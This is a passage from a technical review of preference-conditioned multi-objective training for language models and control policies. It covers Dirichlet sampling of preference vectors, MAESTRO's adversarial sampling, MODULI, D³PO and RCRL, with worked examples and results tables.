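Whatever signal a preference-conditioned model learns from, its developers have to choose which preference vectors to sample during training. The choice matters because real models have limited capacity and training time, so they tend to learn best the trade-offs that are sampled most often. It would hardly matter for a perfect learner since, as Lee and colleagues note, a model that is optimal at every preference vector is also optimal under any sampling distribution.

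### The Dirichlet distribution

The usual choice is a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, which has a single setting, the concentration α. For two objectives, the probability density of a helpfulness weight *w* is proportional to

*w*^(α−1) × (1 − *w*)^(α−1)

With α = 1, every weight is equally likely. A smaller α favours weights near 0 and 1, and a larger α favours weights near one-half. For any α, the objectives have equal weights on average.

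The table shows which preferences a model trains on at three values of α. The last two columns use the four-answer example and give the average weighted return that a model loses by following each of two flawed policies. One ignores the preference vector and always gives B, the answer with safeguards. The other gives only A, the full answer, or C, the refusal, whichever scores higher.

| α | Over 90% of the weight on one objective | Both weights between 40% and 60% | Loss from always giving B | Loss from giving only A or C |
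|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% of draws | 13% of draws | 0.153 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 0.100 | 0.025 |
| 5 | 0.2% | 47% | 0.018 | 0.057 |

At α = 0.5, a model that never compromises performs only 0.016 worse, so training does little to teach it B. A model that ignores the preference vector performs only 0.018 worse at α = 5, so training there does little to teach it anything other than B.

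The same α also produces extreme preferences less often as the number of objectives grows. Under uniform sampling (α = 1), the chance that one objective gets over 90% of the weight is 20% with two objectives, 3% with three and 0.05%, or about one draw in 2,000, with five.

Developers can sample other settings in the same way. Wang and colleagues vary the strength of the KL penalty along with the weights, so users can also choose how far the model moves from its starting point.

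### Two kinds of collapse

Gupta and colleagues saw both problems when they trained MO-ODPO with α set to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5. On Anthropic-HH, a low α produced a model that could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On TL;DR, a high α produced summaries that clustered around a single point on the front, whatever the weights. An α of 1.0 worked best on Anthropic-HH and 0.7 worked best on TL;DR, for both MO-ODPO and the RL model with weights in its prompt.

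The paper doesn't explain why the two datasets fail in opposite ways. Perhaps a chat model already has two distinct styles, answering and refusing, and needs training on intermediate weights to learn what lies between them. Summaries differ more gradually, so the model may need extreme weights to learn to use the preference vector at all.

The collapse on TL;DR didn't require an extreme setting. Even at α = 1.5, the highest value in the sweep, about one draw in ten puts over 90% of the weight on one objective. But each result comes from a single run, so the sweep is stronger evidence that collapse happens than that α = 0.7 is better than α = 1.0.

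### Starting at equal weights and widening

Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2024), in *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters*, argue against any random sampling of preference vectors. If each training batch uses one random vector, two draws in a row near (1, 0) barely train the second objective, and a jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1) abruptly changes what the shared parameters are trained to do. Drawing several random vectors per batch helps, but they can still cluster.

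Their method, PaLoRA, uses a fixed set of evenly spaced vectors in every batch. All of them start at equal weights and spread out as training goes on. If *v* is one of the fixed vectors, the weight on objective *k* is

*w*ₖ = *v*ₖ^(τ/*Q*) / Σⱼ *v*ⱼ^(τ/*Q*)

where τ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, and *Q* controls the speed. For *v* = (0.8, 0.2), an exponent of 0 gives equal weights, 0.5 gives (0.67, 0.33), 1 gives *v* itself, and 2 gives (0.94, 0.06). The idea is that neural networks learn general features first and specialise later, so the training preferences should do the same.

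If *Q* is below 1, the schedule goes past *v*. Karouzos and Aletras set *Q* to 0.3 for LambdaMix, so the exponent reaches 1 after 150 of the 500 updates and about 3.3 by the end. A vector of (0.8, 0.2) would therefore finish near (0.99, 0.01). Such a schedule trains the model on compromises early and extremes late, and the equal-weight vector may be the only one that still trains a compromise at the end.

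Dimitriadis and colleagues tested the fixed schedule on images that each contain two handwritten digits, with one objective per digit. After each pass through the data, they evaluated the model at eleven preference vectors and counted how many produced results not dominated by those of another vector. The count stayed steady with the fixed schedule but fluctuated with random draws. In a larger search with three to nine vectors per batch, random sampling sometimes reached a high hypervolume, but it often left some preference vectors with dominated results. The fixed schedule was also less sensitive to its settings.

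This is decent evidence that widening helps small image networks. Whether it helps language models is less clear, because Karouzos and Aletras's ablations vary other parts of LambdaMix.

### How MAESTRO chooses preferences

A schedule still has to be chosen before anyone knows which preferences the model will find difficult. MAESTRO instead adjusts the Dirichlet distribution during training. It gives each objective its own concentration, so α is now a list, and solves

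max over θ of min over α of E_w [ *G*(*w*, θ) ], with *w* drawn from Dirichlet(α)

Here *G*(*w*, θ) is the average weighted reward the model receives when prompted with *w*. The ratio of the concentrations α determines where the draws are centred, and their sum determines how tightly they cluster. Training the model raises the average of *G* over the draws, while an adversary, which is an update rule for α, lowers it by moving the draws towards preferences with low returns.

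Lee and colleagues motivate this with a simple proof that a model can have a high average score while doing badly on a minority of preferences. Suppose one model scores 0.8 on 90% of preference draws and 0.4 on the rest, while another scores 0.7 and 0.5 on the same two groups. The first model has a higher average (0.76 versus 0.68) but a lower worst-case score (0.4 versus 0.5).

Each iteration has five steps:

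1. Draw eight preference vectors from the current distribution, write each into a different prompt and generate an answer to each.
2. Score the answers on every objective. Convert the scores to smoothed ranks between 0 and 1, using the pairwise comparison described earlier. An answer's payoff *R* is the weighted sum of its ranks under its own preference vector.
3. Estimate how a change in each concentration would affect the average payoff, and adjust α to lower it.
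4. Draw new preference vectors from the updated distribution for 64 prompts and generate answers.
5. Update the language model with PPO, using the raw rewards. A separate value estimate for each objective gives a separate advantage, and the trainer combines the advantages using the preference weights.

Step 3 needs a gradient, but α affects the payoff only through which preference vectors are drawn. The score-function identity gets around this:

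gradient of E[*R*] = E[ (*R* − *b*) × gradient of log *p*(*w*) ]

where *p*(*w*) is the Dirichlet density and *b* is the batch's mean payoff, which reduces noise. For objective *m*, the estimate is

*g*ₘ = average of (*R* − *b*) × (log *w*ₘ − ψ(αₘ) + ψ(sum of all α))

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. In practice, the digamma terms cancel because *R* − *b* averages to zero over the batch. What remains is the covariance between the payoff and log *w*ₘ. The update is then

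αₘ ← αₘ × exp(−η*g*ₘ)

with a step size η of 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three. Multiplying by an exponential keeps every concentration positive. MAESTRO also restricts each one to between 0.001 and 100.

### One update by hand

Suppose both concentrations start at 1 and the batch has only three draws, to keep the arithmetic short. The model gives answers A, B and C from the four-answer example.

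| Preference vector | Answer | Helpfulness rank | Harmlessness rank | Payoff *R* | *R* − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | A | 0.643 | 0.322 | 0.611 | +0.025 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | B | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.536 | −0.050 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | C | 0.322 | 0.643 | 0.611 | +0.025 |

The helpfulness rank of A, for example, is the average of σ(1.0 − 0.7) and σ(1.0 − 0.1). For the helpfulness concentration,

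*g* = (0.025 × log 0.9 − 0.050 × log 0.5 + 0.025 × log 0.1) / 3 = −0.0085

The harmlessness concentration has the same *g* by symmetry, so both concentrations rise from 1 to about 1.0009, and the next draws will be very slightly closer to equal weights. If only the draw at (0.1, 0.9) had had a low payoff, the harmlessness concentration would have risen and the helpfulness concentration would have fallen.

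These steps are small, so the adversary generally adjusts the distribution gradually. One pass through the 30,000 BeaverTails training prompts takes about 470 batches of 64. If every batch looked like this one, both concentrations would end near 1.5. Rewards with a wider spread produce larger steps.

### Why the adversary is a distribution

A simpler adversary would select only the worst preference vector for training. Without limits on the distribution, the minimisation would do the same, because an average is lowest when all the probability is on the lowest value. The model would then train on one trade-off at a time, and the training preference could jump across the simplex whenever a different vector became the worst.

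A Dirichlet distribution with limited concentrations always spreads its samples over a range of preference vectors. With both concentrations at 100, the helpfulness weight still has a standard deviation of about 0.035. Lee and colleagues prove that limiting the concentrations reduces robustness only slightly. With two objectives, if the return changes by at most *L* times the total change in the weights, the adversary's worst case is within about 0.14*L* of the true worst case.

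The Dirichlet shape is also restrictive, though, because with two objectives its density has at most one peak between the ends. If a model did badly at helpfulness weights of 0.3 and 0.7 but well at 0.5, the adversary couldn't focus on both 0.3 and 0.7 without also drawing many weights near 0.5.

### Results

On both BeaverTails tasks, MAESTRO had the best average over five seeds on every measure in the table below. The strongest baseline was Bone Soups, which blends models each trained on a skewed mixture of the rewards. Worst-preference return is the lowest weighted return across all preference vectors in the test grid.

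| Task | Method | Hypervolume | Mean weighted return | Worst-preference return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless–helpful | MAESTRO | 10.590 | 1.320 | 0.760 |
| Harmless–helpful | Bone Soups | 9.475 | 1.124 | 0.407 |
| Humour–helpful | MAESTRO | 8.867 | 1.505 | 1.084 |
| Humour–helpful | Bone Soups | 6.976 | 1.232 | 0.665 |
| Summarisation | MAESTRO | 1.478 | 0.604 | −0.282 |
| Summarisation | Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | −0.184 |

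The differences on BeaverTails are much larger than the variation between seeds. On harmless–helpful, for example, the standard deviation of hypervolume was 0.22 for MAESTRO and 0.11 for Bone Soups.

On summarisation, by contrast, the hypervolumes were practically tied, and MAESTRO came fourth of five methods on worst-preference return, the measure closest to what it optimises. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how little the two objectives conflict. The reward models for summary quality and faithfulness ranked pairs of answers the same way 44% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance, so one summary can often do well on both. With another summary-quality reward model, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every weighting. Separate specialists also spread out only slightly, so there was little trade-off for any method to find.

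### Does the adversary help?

In an ablation on Anthropic-HH, Lee and colleagues replaced the adversary with fixed Dirichlet distributions at α = 0.5, 1 and 5. This tests the adversary's contribution to the lead better than the results table, which compares complete methods and so can't isolate it.

On harmless–helpful, α = 5 was the best of the three. MAESTRO covered about the same range with a better trade-off at every point. On humour–helpful, α = 5 was the worst and the front collapsed. A low α did better, but none of the fixed distributions covered the hardest regions, and MAESTRO's lead was much larger. These results partly agree with Gupta and colleagues' sweep. In both studies, sampling closer to the centre helped with harmlessness and helpfulness but hurt on the other task.

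The ablation supports the claim that none of these values works everywhere. It is weaker evidence that α needs to change during training, because it tested no values between 1 and 5 and no fixed distribution that favours one objective over the other, as the adversary can. A useful control would train a new model with α fixed at the adversary's final values. If that model did equally well, MAESTRO would mainly be an efficient way to tune α. A comparison with a widening schedule would also help.

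Other settings mattered less. Making the ranks sharper or smoother had little effect, and MAESTRO had a better front than Bone Soups at all three learning rates tested.

The KL penalty may matter more. A helpfulness specialist is trained on the helpfulness reward at full weight, but any part of a conditioned model's behaviour that doesn't respond to *w* is trained on it only at the average weight, which is one-half for two objectives under symmetric sampling. The same β therefore restrains that behaviour twice as strongly relative to the reward. Lee and colleagues got better fronts when they divided β by the number of objectives, but they also raised the target for how far the model could move from its starting point, which may explain part of the improvement.

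### Under-trained or just hard?

In the worked update, A, B and C were already the best possible answers for their preference vectors, but the update still moved training towards equal weights because the best achievable return is lower there. It is 0.70 at equal weights, compared with 0.91 at (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). A low return can mean that the model needs more training, or only that the objectives conflict and no model could do better.

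To tell these apart, the adversary would need to look at the shortfall

*V*\*(*w*) − *G*(*w*, θ)

where *V*\*(*w*) is the best return that any setting of the parameters can achieve at *w*. In the worked update, the shortfall is zero at all three preference vectors, so an adversary that used it would leave α alone.

MAESTRO's payoff corrects for a different problem, shifts in an objective's overall score level. If every harmlessness score fell by 5, raw returns would drop most at preferences that favour harmlessness, even though the answers were the same. The ranks wouldn't change, because they compare answers only on the same objective. But Lee and colleagues explain in their appendix that the payoff adjusts for each objective's average level in the batch and doesn't subtract *V*\*(*w*). They call the update a "semi-gradient heuristic" and claim only that it moves sampling towards preferences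 with lower payoffs relative to the batch.

They also report that returns were far higher at the corners of the simplex than near the centre, and conclude that the adversary focuses on genuine conflicts. That may be true, but the lower returns don't show that preferences near the centre were under-trained. The best achievable return is convex in the weights, so even a fully trained model would often have lower returns there.

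The humour–helpful ablation suggests that the problem wasn't severe in practice. Sampling heavily from the centre made the front collapse on that task, so if the adversary had settled at the centre, MAESTRO should have collapsed too. The comparisons of worst-preference return are also fair in this respect, since every method faces the same conflict between objectives at a given preference vector.

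Measuring the shortfall directly would be slow, because estimating *V*\*(*w*) at even one preference vector means training a specialist, which takes about as long as the whole MAESTRO run. A faster approach might be to track whether returns at each preference are still improving. A preference with a low but rising return should probably be sampled more often, while one whose return has stayed flat despite plenty of training may have reached its limit.

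## Conditioned policies for control tasks

A control policy acts many times per episode, for example by setting the torque at each joint of a simulated robot, and the simulator returns a reward vector after every action. The typical conflict is between running fast and saving energy. Learning by trial and error can be slow, expensive or dangerous, so developers may train on recorded behaviour instead. They then can't choose which preference vectors to sample, because the recordings already determine them.

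### Asking for an outcome

*Pareto Conditioned Networks* (Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé, 2022) conditions the policy on the return the user wants on each objective instead of a preference vector. The policy also takes the current state and the number of steps left as input, and it outputs a score for each possible action.

The training data come from the policy's own past episodes. The trainer treats the result of each episode as if someone had asked for it. Suppose a three-step episode earned rewards of (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 0) for speed and energy saving. Without discounting, the training examples label the first action as the right one for getting (7, 5) in three steps, the second for (6, 2) in two steps, and the third for (4, 0) in one step.

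*Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019) had used this idea with a single reward. Finding better episodes is difficult because the method relies on generalisation and chance to improve on the episodes it was trained on. Reymond and colleagues start with random behaviour, alternate between collecting episodes and retraining, and prune the data so that the remaining episodes cover different parts of the objective space.

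As with RiC's target scores, users can ask for outcomes in the dips of a Pareto front, but they first have to know which returns are possible. The method also doesn't separate returns earned by skill from those earned by luck. Suppose a risky jump earns 10 half the time and nothing otherwise, and every recorded 10 came from jumping. A user who asks for 10 then gets the jump, which earns 5 on average.

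### The D4MORL recordings

In 2023 Zhu, Dang and Grover released D4MORL, a collection of recordings from six simulated robot tasks, five with two objectives and one with three. The recorded policies came from PG-MORL, an evolutionary method that trains a separate policy for each of many weightings. Each recording is labeled with the preference vector it was made for. The "expert" recordings use the best policy for each preference, and the "amateur" recordings add random disturbances.

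Zhu and colleagues adapted several single-objective methods to these data. Three of them learn by imitation:

- BC(P) predicts the recorded action from the state and the preference vector.
- MORvS(P) also takes the average return still to come on each objective.
- MODT(P) uses a transformer, which reads the recent sequence of returns, states and actions along with the preference vector.

*MODULI* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compared all three on both kinds of recording. MORvS(P) had a higher hypervolume than the transformer in 11 of 12 cases, so the more elaborate network didn't help. Including the return as an input often improved results. On the expert recordings of Walker2d, a two-legged robot, MORvS(P) scored 5.14, while BC(P), which lacks that input, scored 3.74. With amateur recordings, the network can also use the return to determine which examples to copy when a user requests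 a good result.

### Turning noise into actions

A diffusion policy generates an action by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. To train one, developers mix a recorded action *a* with random noise η:

*x* = √ᾱ × *a* + √(1 − ᾱ) × η

where ᾱ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as the noise increases. The network sees *x*, the noise level *k*, the state *s* and the preference vector, and learns to predict η. If ᾱ = 0.64, *a* = 0.5 and η = 1.0, then *x* = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0. A network that correctly predicts a noise of 1.0 can work backwards to the action, (1.0 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5.

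Classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of the preference vector. The model learns to predict the noise both with the vector and without it, usually because the trainer hides the vector in some examples. During generation, it combines the two predictions:

guided noise = *g* × ε(*x*, *k*, *s*, *w*) + (1 − *g*) × ε(*x*, *k*, *s*)

Here ε is the network's prediction and *g* is the guidance strength. With *g* = 1, the guided noise is simply the prediction with *w*. Suppose that this prediction is 1.0, as above, and the prediction without *w* is 1.2, which implies an action of 0.35, typical across all preferences. With *g* = 1.5, the guided noise is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, which implies an action of 0.575. Guidance therefore pushes the action further from the typical one than the preference vector alone would.

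Kim, Yoo and Woo (2024), in *Pareto Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Diverse Expert Policy Generation*, used such a model to fill in the trade-offs between two experts, for example one who favoured speed and one who favoured economy. They had one set of recordings from each expert and no reward scores. They therefore used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain an expert's behaviour. After inferring one for each expert, they repeatedly inferred new reward functions at set distances from the previous two and trained a policy for each. They then labelled the policies with preference vectors in order and trained one diffusion model to imitate them all.

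The single model's hypervolume was on average 7% higher than that of the policies it imitated. Some of this gain probably arises because one model can produce outcomes between those of the separate policies, and each extra point on a front adds area. Guidance contributed little. On a simulated swimmer, hypervolume was 4.52 with plain imitation, 4.86 with an unguided diffusion model and 4.96 with the best guidance strength tested. The difference between the last two is about the size of the variation between runs.

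In a driving simulator, the two experts were a "comfort" driver, who stayed in lane, and a "sport" driver, who changed lanes to overtake. Policies for intermediate preferences changed lanes more often and drove faster as the preference moved towards the sport driver's. This is useful evidence of interpolation, but it is not evidence about preferences beyond the two experts.

### MODULI

MODULI generates a short sequence of future states instead of a single action. A second network predicts the action that leads from the current state to the next one. The robot takes that action, and the model plans again. The model's inputs include the preference vector and a target return for each objective.

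Targets are hard to set because the best achievable returns depend on the preference vector. Suppose the fastest recording scores 100 for speed and the most economical scores 100 for energy, but recordings with equal weights reach at most (70, 70). If developers scale every return by the overall maximum, the best balanced recording becomes (0.7, 0.7), and no recording achieves a target of (1, 1). Yuan and colleagues instead compare each recording with others that have almost the same preference vector. The best balanced recording then becomes (1, 1), so developers can use the same target at every weighting.

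The choice of scaling mattered more than the use of diffusion, at least on some tasks. On the expert Walker2d recordings, MODULI's hypervolume was 2.70 with overall scaling, lower than that of all three imitation methods, and 5.20 with scaling based on comparison between neighbours. With neighbour-based scaling, MODULI had the highest hypervolume, or tied for it, in 11 of the 12 comparisons on complete data.

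Even then, the model tended to copy the nearest recorded behaviour when it received a preference from outside the data. Yuan and colleagues therefore train an adapter, which they call a slider, to predict how the noise prediction changes per unit of preference:

slider output ≈ [ε(*w* + Δ) − ε(*w* − Δ)] / 2Δ

with Δ no larger than 0.001. If the recordings stop at a speed weight of 0.85 and the user asks for 0.95, the model starts from 0.85. Over ten denoising steps, it moves the preference gradually towards 0.95 and adds a tenth of the slider's correction at each step. This is close to extending a straight line, so it should work best when behaviour keeps changing in the same direction beyond the data.

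### Tests with missing preferences

To test this, Yuan and colleagues sorted the recordings by their first preference weight and deleted 30% of them in two ways. The "Shattered" data lack three separate bands of preferences, so the policy has to interpolate. The "Narrow" data lack 15% of the recordings at each end, so the policy has to extrapolate.

Return deviation is the average squared distance between the returns a policy achieves at missing preferences and the best returns expected there, which a network trained on the complete expert data predicts. Lower is better, although beating the prediction also increases the deviation. The table gives results for expert recordings, with MORvS(P) first and MODULI second in each cell. Deviations aren't comparable between tasks because the rewards have different units.

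| Task | Deviation, three bands missing | Deviation, ends missing | Hypervolume lost, ends missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 160, 140 | 370, 250 | 4.7%, 0.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 100, 70 | 290, 170 | 5.5%, 0.5% |
| Hopper | 1,100, 220 | 1,370, 2,420 | 2.0%, 2.4% |
| Swimmer | 16, 6 | 39, 10 | 4.3%, 0.9% |
| Walker2d | 650, 150 | 1,450, 280 | 5.6%, 1.9% |
| Hopper, three objectives | 1,600, 1,280 | 2,240, 2,380 | 2.9%, 5.6% |

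MODULI interpolated better than MORvS(P) on all six tasks. It extrapolated better on four, but worse on both versions of Hopper, a one-legged robot. With the amateur recordings, MODULI was again better on all six tasks with missing bands and on four of the six with missing ends. So its advantage was less consistent outside the range of the recordings than inside it.

Hypervolume alone would not have revealed most of the interpolation problem. With three bands missing, neither method lost more than 1% of its hypervolume on any two-objective task, even though MORvS(P) had five times MODULI's deviation on Hopper. The loss is small because the outcomes on either side of a gap already dominate most of the area under it.

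The slider seems to explain part of the advantage. Yuan and colleagues removed it on nine tasks where the training data lacked the ends of the preference range, and hypervolume fell and deviation rose on most of them. These tests are still fairly easy, because the missing ends border a well-covered range.

MODULI no longer has the best results on this benchmark. In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026), Yang, Sun and colleagues reported that their method, FP2, beat MODULI and other earlier methods on most D4MORL tasks. FP2 replaces diffusion with a flow, in which the network learns the direction from a noise sample straight to a recorded trajectory. The network trains first on a broad set of recordings, then on only those from the best two fronts. An optional third stage uses a few recordings from new tasks or from the missing preferences.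 Only results from before this stage test generalisation to the missing preferences, because the network may train on them during it.

### Learning by interaction

A policy trained in a simulator doesn't depend on which preferences someone recorded, but it can still cover the Pareto front poorly. In *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026) attribute this to interference between objectives when the trainer applies the preference weights early, and to collapse, in which the policy behaves the same way for different preferences. Their method, D³PO, is a version of PPO meant to fix both problems.

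PPO compares the new probability of an action with its probability when the policy collected the data. Call the ratio ρ and the action's advantage *A*. PPO maximises

min( ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × *A* )

where clip keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. Once a good action has become more than 20% likelier, this formula gives no incentive to raise its probability further.

Most earlier versions combine the objectives into one weighted advantage and then clip it. D³PO clips each objective separately and then applies the weights. In an example from Ambadkar and colleagues, an action has advantages of +1.0 and −0.9 on two equally weighted objectives, so its weighted advantage is 0.05. The table shows how strongly each version pushes the action's probability up or down.

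| Ratio ρ | Weights before clipping | Weights after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 1.3 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 0.7 | +0.05 | +0.50 |

Ambadkar and colleagues argue that early weighting throws away a valid signal at 1.3, and they found that opposite signs cancelled up to 65% of the advantages' total magnitude. But cancellation can be correct. If a user weights two objectives equally, an action that helps one about as much as it harms the other should get a small update. Inside the clipping range, D³PO gives exactly the same update as early weighting. Outside it, D³PO pulls the action's probability back towards its old value whenever the objectives disagree. Its benefit may therefore come from more cautious updates to disputed actions rather than from keeping a signal that other methods lose.

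To prevent collapse, D³PO compares the policy's action probabilities at *w* and at a nearby vector *w*′, and adds a penalty:

( KL(π at *w* ‖ π at *w*′) − α × |*w* − *w*′| )²

The distance |*w* − *w*′| is the sum of the absolute changes in the weights. With α = 1, the vectors (0.50, 0.50) and (0.55, 0.45) have a target divergence of 0.1, and a policy that treats them identically incurs a penalty of 0.01. The penalty measures only how much the behaviour changes, so the policy still has to learn from the rewards which way to change. The target also doesn't fit a smooth policy perfectly, because halving a small change in the weights would cut the divergence to about a quarter but the target only by half.

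### What D³PO's results show

Ambadkar and colleagues trained D³PO and five earlier methods for five million simulator steps on each task. The table compares D³PO with the best earlier result on each measure. Hypervolumes use a different scale for each task.

| Task | Objectives | Hypervolume: D³PO, best earlier | Mean weighted return: D³PO, best earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 | 1.35, 1.20 | 248, 234 |
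| Hopper | 3 | 2.20, 1.70 | 176, 162 |
| Ant | 2 | 2.88, 1.17 | 398, 216 |
| Ant | 3 | 3.65, 1.08 | 222, 136 |
| Humanoid | 2 | 4.03, 2.08 | 556, 367 |
| Building heating | 9 | 7.77, 6.38 | 3,500, 3,440 |

D³PO's leads on Ant and Humanoid are large. It also works with nine objectives, far more than most of the language-model studies use, though its lead in mean weighted return is then under 2%. Ambadkar and colleagues point out that the published results for two earlier methods, C-MORL and PG-MORL (whose policies produced the D4MORL recordings), took six to eight times more simulator steps than stated, because several processes ran in parallel. D³PO therefore outperforms them at an equal number of steps, but they might do better with more.

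Shorter runs of 1.5 million steps tested the two remedies. On Humanoid, hypervolume was 1.50 with early weighting, 2.67 when the trainer also normalised each objective's advantages first, and 3.76 with late weighting. Normalisation therefore added 1.17 and late weighting 1.09, although Ambadkar and colleagues describe the gain from late weighting as the larger one. Late weighting mattered more on Ant, and all three versions were close on Hopper.

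Removing the diversity penalty lowered hypervolume on Humanoid from 3.76 to 2.32, and the policy produced the same outcome for every preference. Any penalty strength from 0.01 to 1 prevented this collapse. On Ant, the penalty made almost no difference to hypervolume (1.91 against 1.86), so collapse seems to be a much more serious problem on some tasks than on others.

The choice of training preferences could matter here too. D³PO draws a new preference vector for each episode. According to *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some control methods sample preferences uniformly, while others favour directions in which the policy already does well. MAESTRO does roughly the opposite of the second group, moving towards preferences with low returns.

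### Obeying the preference vector

A policy that covers a wide Pareto front is of little use if its outcomes don't match the preferences it is given. In *Preference Controllable Reinforcement Learning with Advanced Multi-Objective Optimization*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) train explicitly for this match. Their framework, PCRL, computes a gradient for each objective and then looks for a combined direction that suits them all. Their algorithm for this step, PreCo, also pushes outcomes towards the region of the front that matches the preference vector. In tests with up to six objectives, they found much better control than with earlier methods.

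The extra step takes a lot of computation because each update requires solving a small optimisation problem. In Ambadkar and colleagues' tests, PreCo didn't finish the building task in five days. D³PO had a higher hypervolume and mean weighted return than PreCo on the other five tasks.

Those comparisons don't show which method follows preferences more closely, and hypervolume can't measure this. As de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, expected utility often has the same flaw, because researchers compute it by picking the best outcome in the whole set for each preference. Ambadkar and colleagues avoid this by using mean weighted return, but a good average can still hide outcomes that move in the wrong direction when the preference changes.

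de las Heras Molins and colleagues propose measuring the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return, for example with Kendall's tau. Applying this measure to D³PO and PreCo would test PCRL's main claim directly.

### Many rewards from one kind of experience

Practising under many preferences takes simulator time. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (RCRL; Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) collects experience under one main reward and trains on many. It stores the separate parts of each reward, such as progress and effort. Suppose a step scores 1.0 for progress and 0.5 for effort, and the main reward subtracts 0.2 times the effort. The step is then worth 0.9. With an effort penalty four times larger, the same step is worth 0.6, and the network can learn from it with the new penalty as an input.

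Envelope Q-learning also reuses stored steps under new preferences, but it collects those steps by acting under many preferences, whereas RCRL always acts under the main reward. By default, about half of RCRL's training examples use the main reward and the rest use alternatives.

Nauman and colleagues mainly wanted better performance on the original task, and adding RCRL to a strong existing method improved it by around 10% across 23 tasks. Steerability was a secondary benefit, which they tested on three tasks by asking for different running speeds, standing heights and effort penalties. The average score on these alternatives was 0.58, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training. This was close to the score of a version that was trained under all the rewards and used three times as many simulator steps.

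RCRL followed requests less closely the further they were from the main task. This is expected, since a robot that always practises sprinting records few examples of steady walking. On a separate set of ten tasks with equal simulator time, a method that practised under many preferences did slightly better than RCRL on the alternatives and worse on the main reward. RCRL therefore suits an operator who has one usual setting and occasionally needs a similar one.

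In these experiments, the extra rewards improved the main task when the network that estimates returns had 2.5 million parameters, but not when it had 0.3 million. Conditioning worked about equally well with fixed preference vectors, learned codes or separate output layers, but removing the conditioning input hurt performance.

Nauman and colleagues also measured how often each alternative reward pulled the return estimates against the main reward. Those that conflicted more often tended to help the main task more (a correlation of 0.51), which complicates the idea that conflicting gradients are harmful. D³PO's diagnosis concerns the policy's updates rather than the return estimates, so both findings can be true. But counting conflicts, as Ambadkar and colleagues do, isn't enough to show that the conflicts cause incomplete fronts.

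## How well conditioning transfers to unseen preferences

Papers often claim that conditioned models generalise to unseen preferences, but the claim can mean at least five things. The preference vector can be new, or its numbers can refer to something new.

| What is new | Example, for a model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| A vector between trained ones | 37% helpful, after training at 30% and 40% | MOC's held-out vectors |
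| A vector in a barely trained region | 95% helpful, after training mostly near equal weights | LambdaMix's sweep over eleven weightings |
| The number of objectives | Humour as a third weight | Rewriting requests that combine two trained attributes |
| The objectives themselves | Humour in place of harmlessness | MAESTRO's prefix swap |
| The judge | A reward model that played no part in training | New scores for existing answers from MAESTRO and its baselines |

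Success on one kind of unseen preference is weak evidence of success on the others. A model could perfectly follow a 37% weight that it never saw in training and still fail when given a new objective.

### Between trained vectors

*One Model for All* has the most direct test of unseen preference vectors. It trained MOC on eleven vectors, from (0, 1) to (1, 0) in steps of 0.1, then tested it on four groups of vectors whose weights were random whole percentages. It also ran the same test on RiC, which conditions on target scores. Hypervolumes are comparable only within a row.

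| Objectives | Measure | MOC, groups 1 to 4 | RiC, groups 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness | Hypervolume | 17.0, 19.7, 17.4, 19.0 | 16.7, 16.3, 16.3, 16.6 |
| Humour and helpfulness | Kendall's tau | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.8, 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | Hypervolume | 15.0, 14.1, 13.3, 15.6 | 9.5, 10.4, 9.3, 9.7 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | Kendall's tau | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1.0 |

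MOC ordered the outcomes correctly all eight times. The test is fairly easy, because every whole percentage is within 0.05 of a trained weight. A model that rounded each request to the nearest trained vector would also get most of the order right, and would have trouble only when two vectors in a group rounded to the same tenth. Judging by the tau values, each group probably had five vectors, and about two-thirds of random groups of five contain such a pair. The results are therefore decent evidence that MOC interpolates rather than rounds.

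In *One Model for All*, Kendall's tau can count a step as correct even when raising the weight on an objective lowers its score, because the paper orders outcomes by their angle from a fixed point at (−2, −2), not by the score on each objective. Suppose the weight on humour rises and the average scores for humour and helpfulness fall from (1.0, 1.0) to (0.5, −0.5). Helpfulness has fallen further, so the angle has moved towards humour and the step counts as correct.

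The test also can't show how much performance MOC loses at new vectors. Its hypervolumes at the eleven trained vectors were 14.2 and 10.2, lower than in any of the held-out groups. *One Model for All* warns against this comparison because the held-out vectors cover less of the front. But less coverage would lower the held-out hypervolumes, so a different reference point is the more likely explanation. The results show that MOC beat RiC at new vectors, but not that it performed as well there as at trained ones.

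Karouzos and Aletras had much less success with their own version of MOC. Across four models on PKU-SafeRLHF, an objective's score fell in 38 of the 80 steps that raised its weight, about what chance would give. Their version replaced MOC's learned value estimates with comparisons within groups of answers, halved its tolerance for mismatches and used a far lower learning rate. The two results therefore don't contradict each other, but MOC's control may depend on training details.

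### Why new vectors can be a weak test

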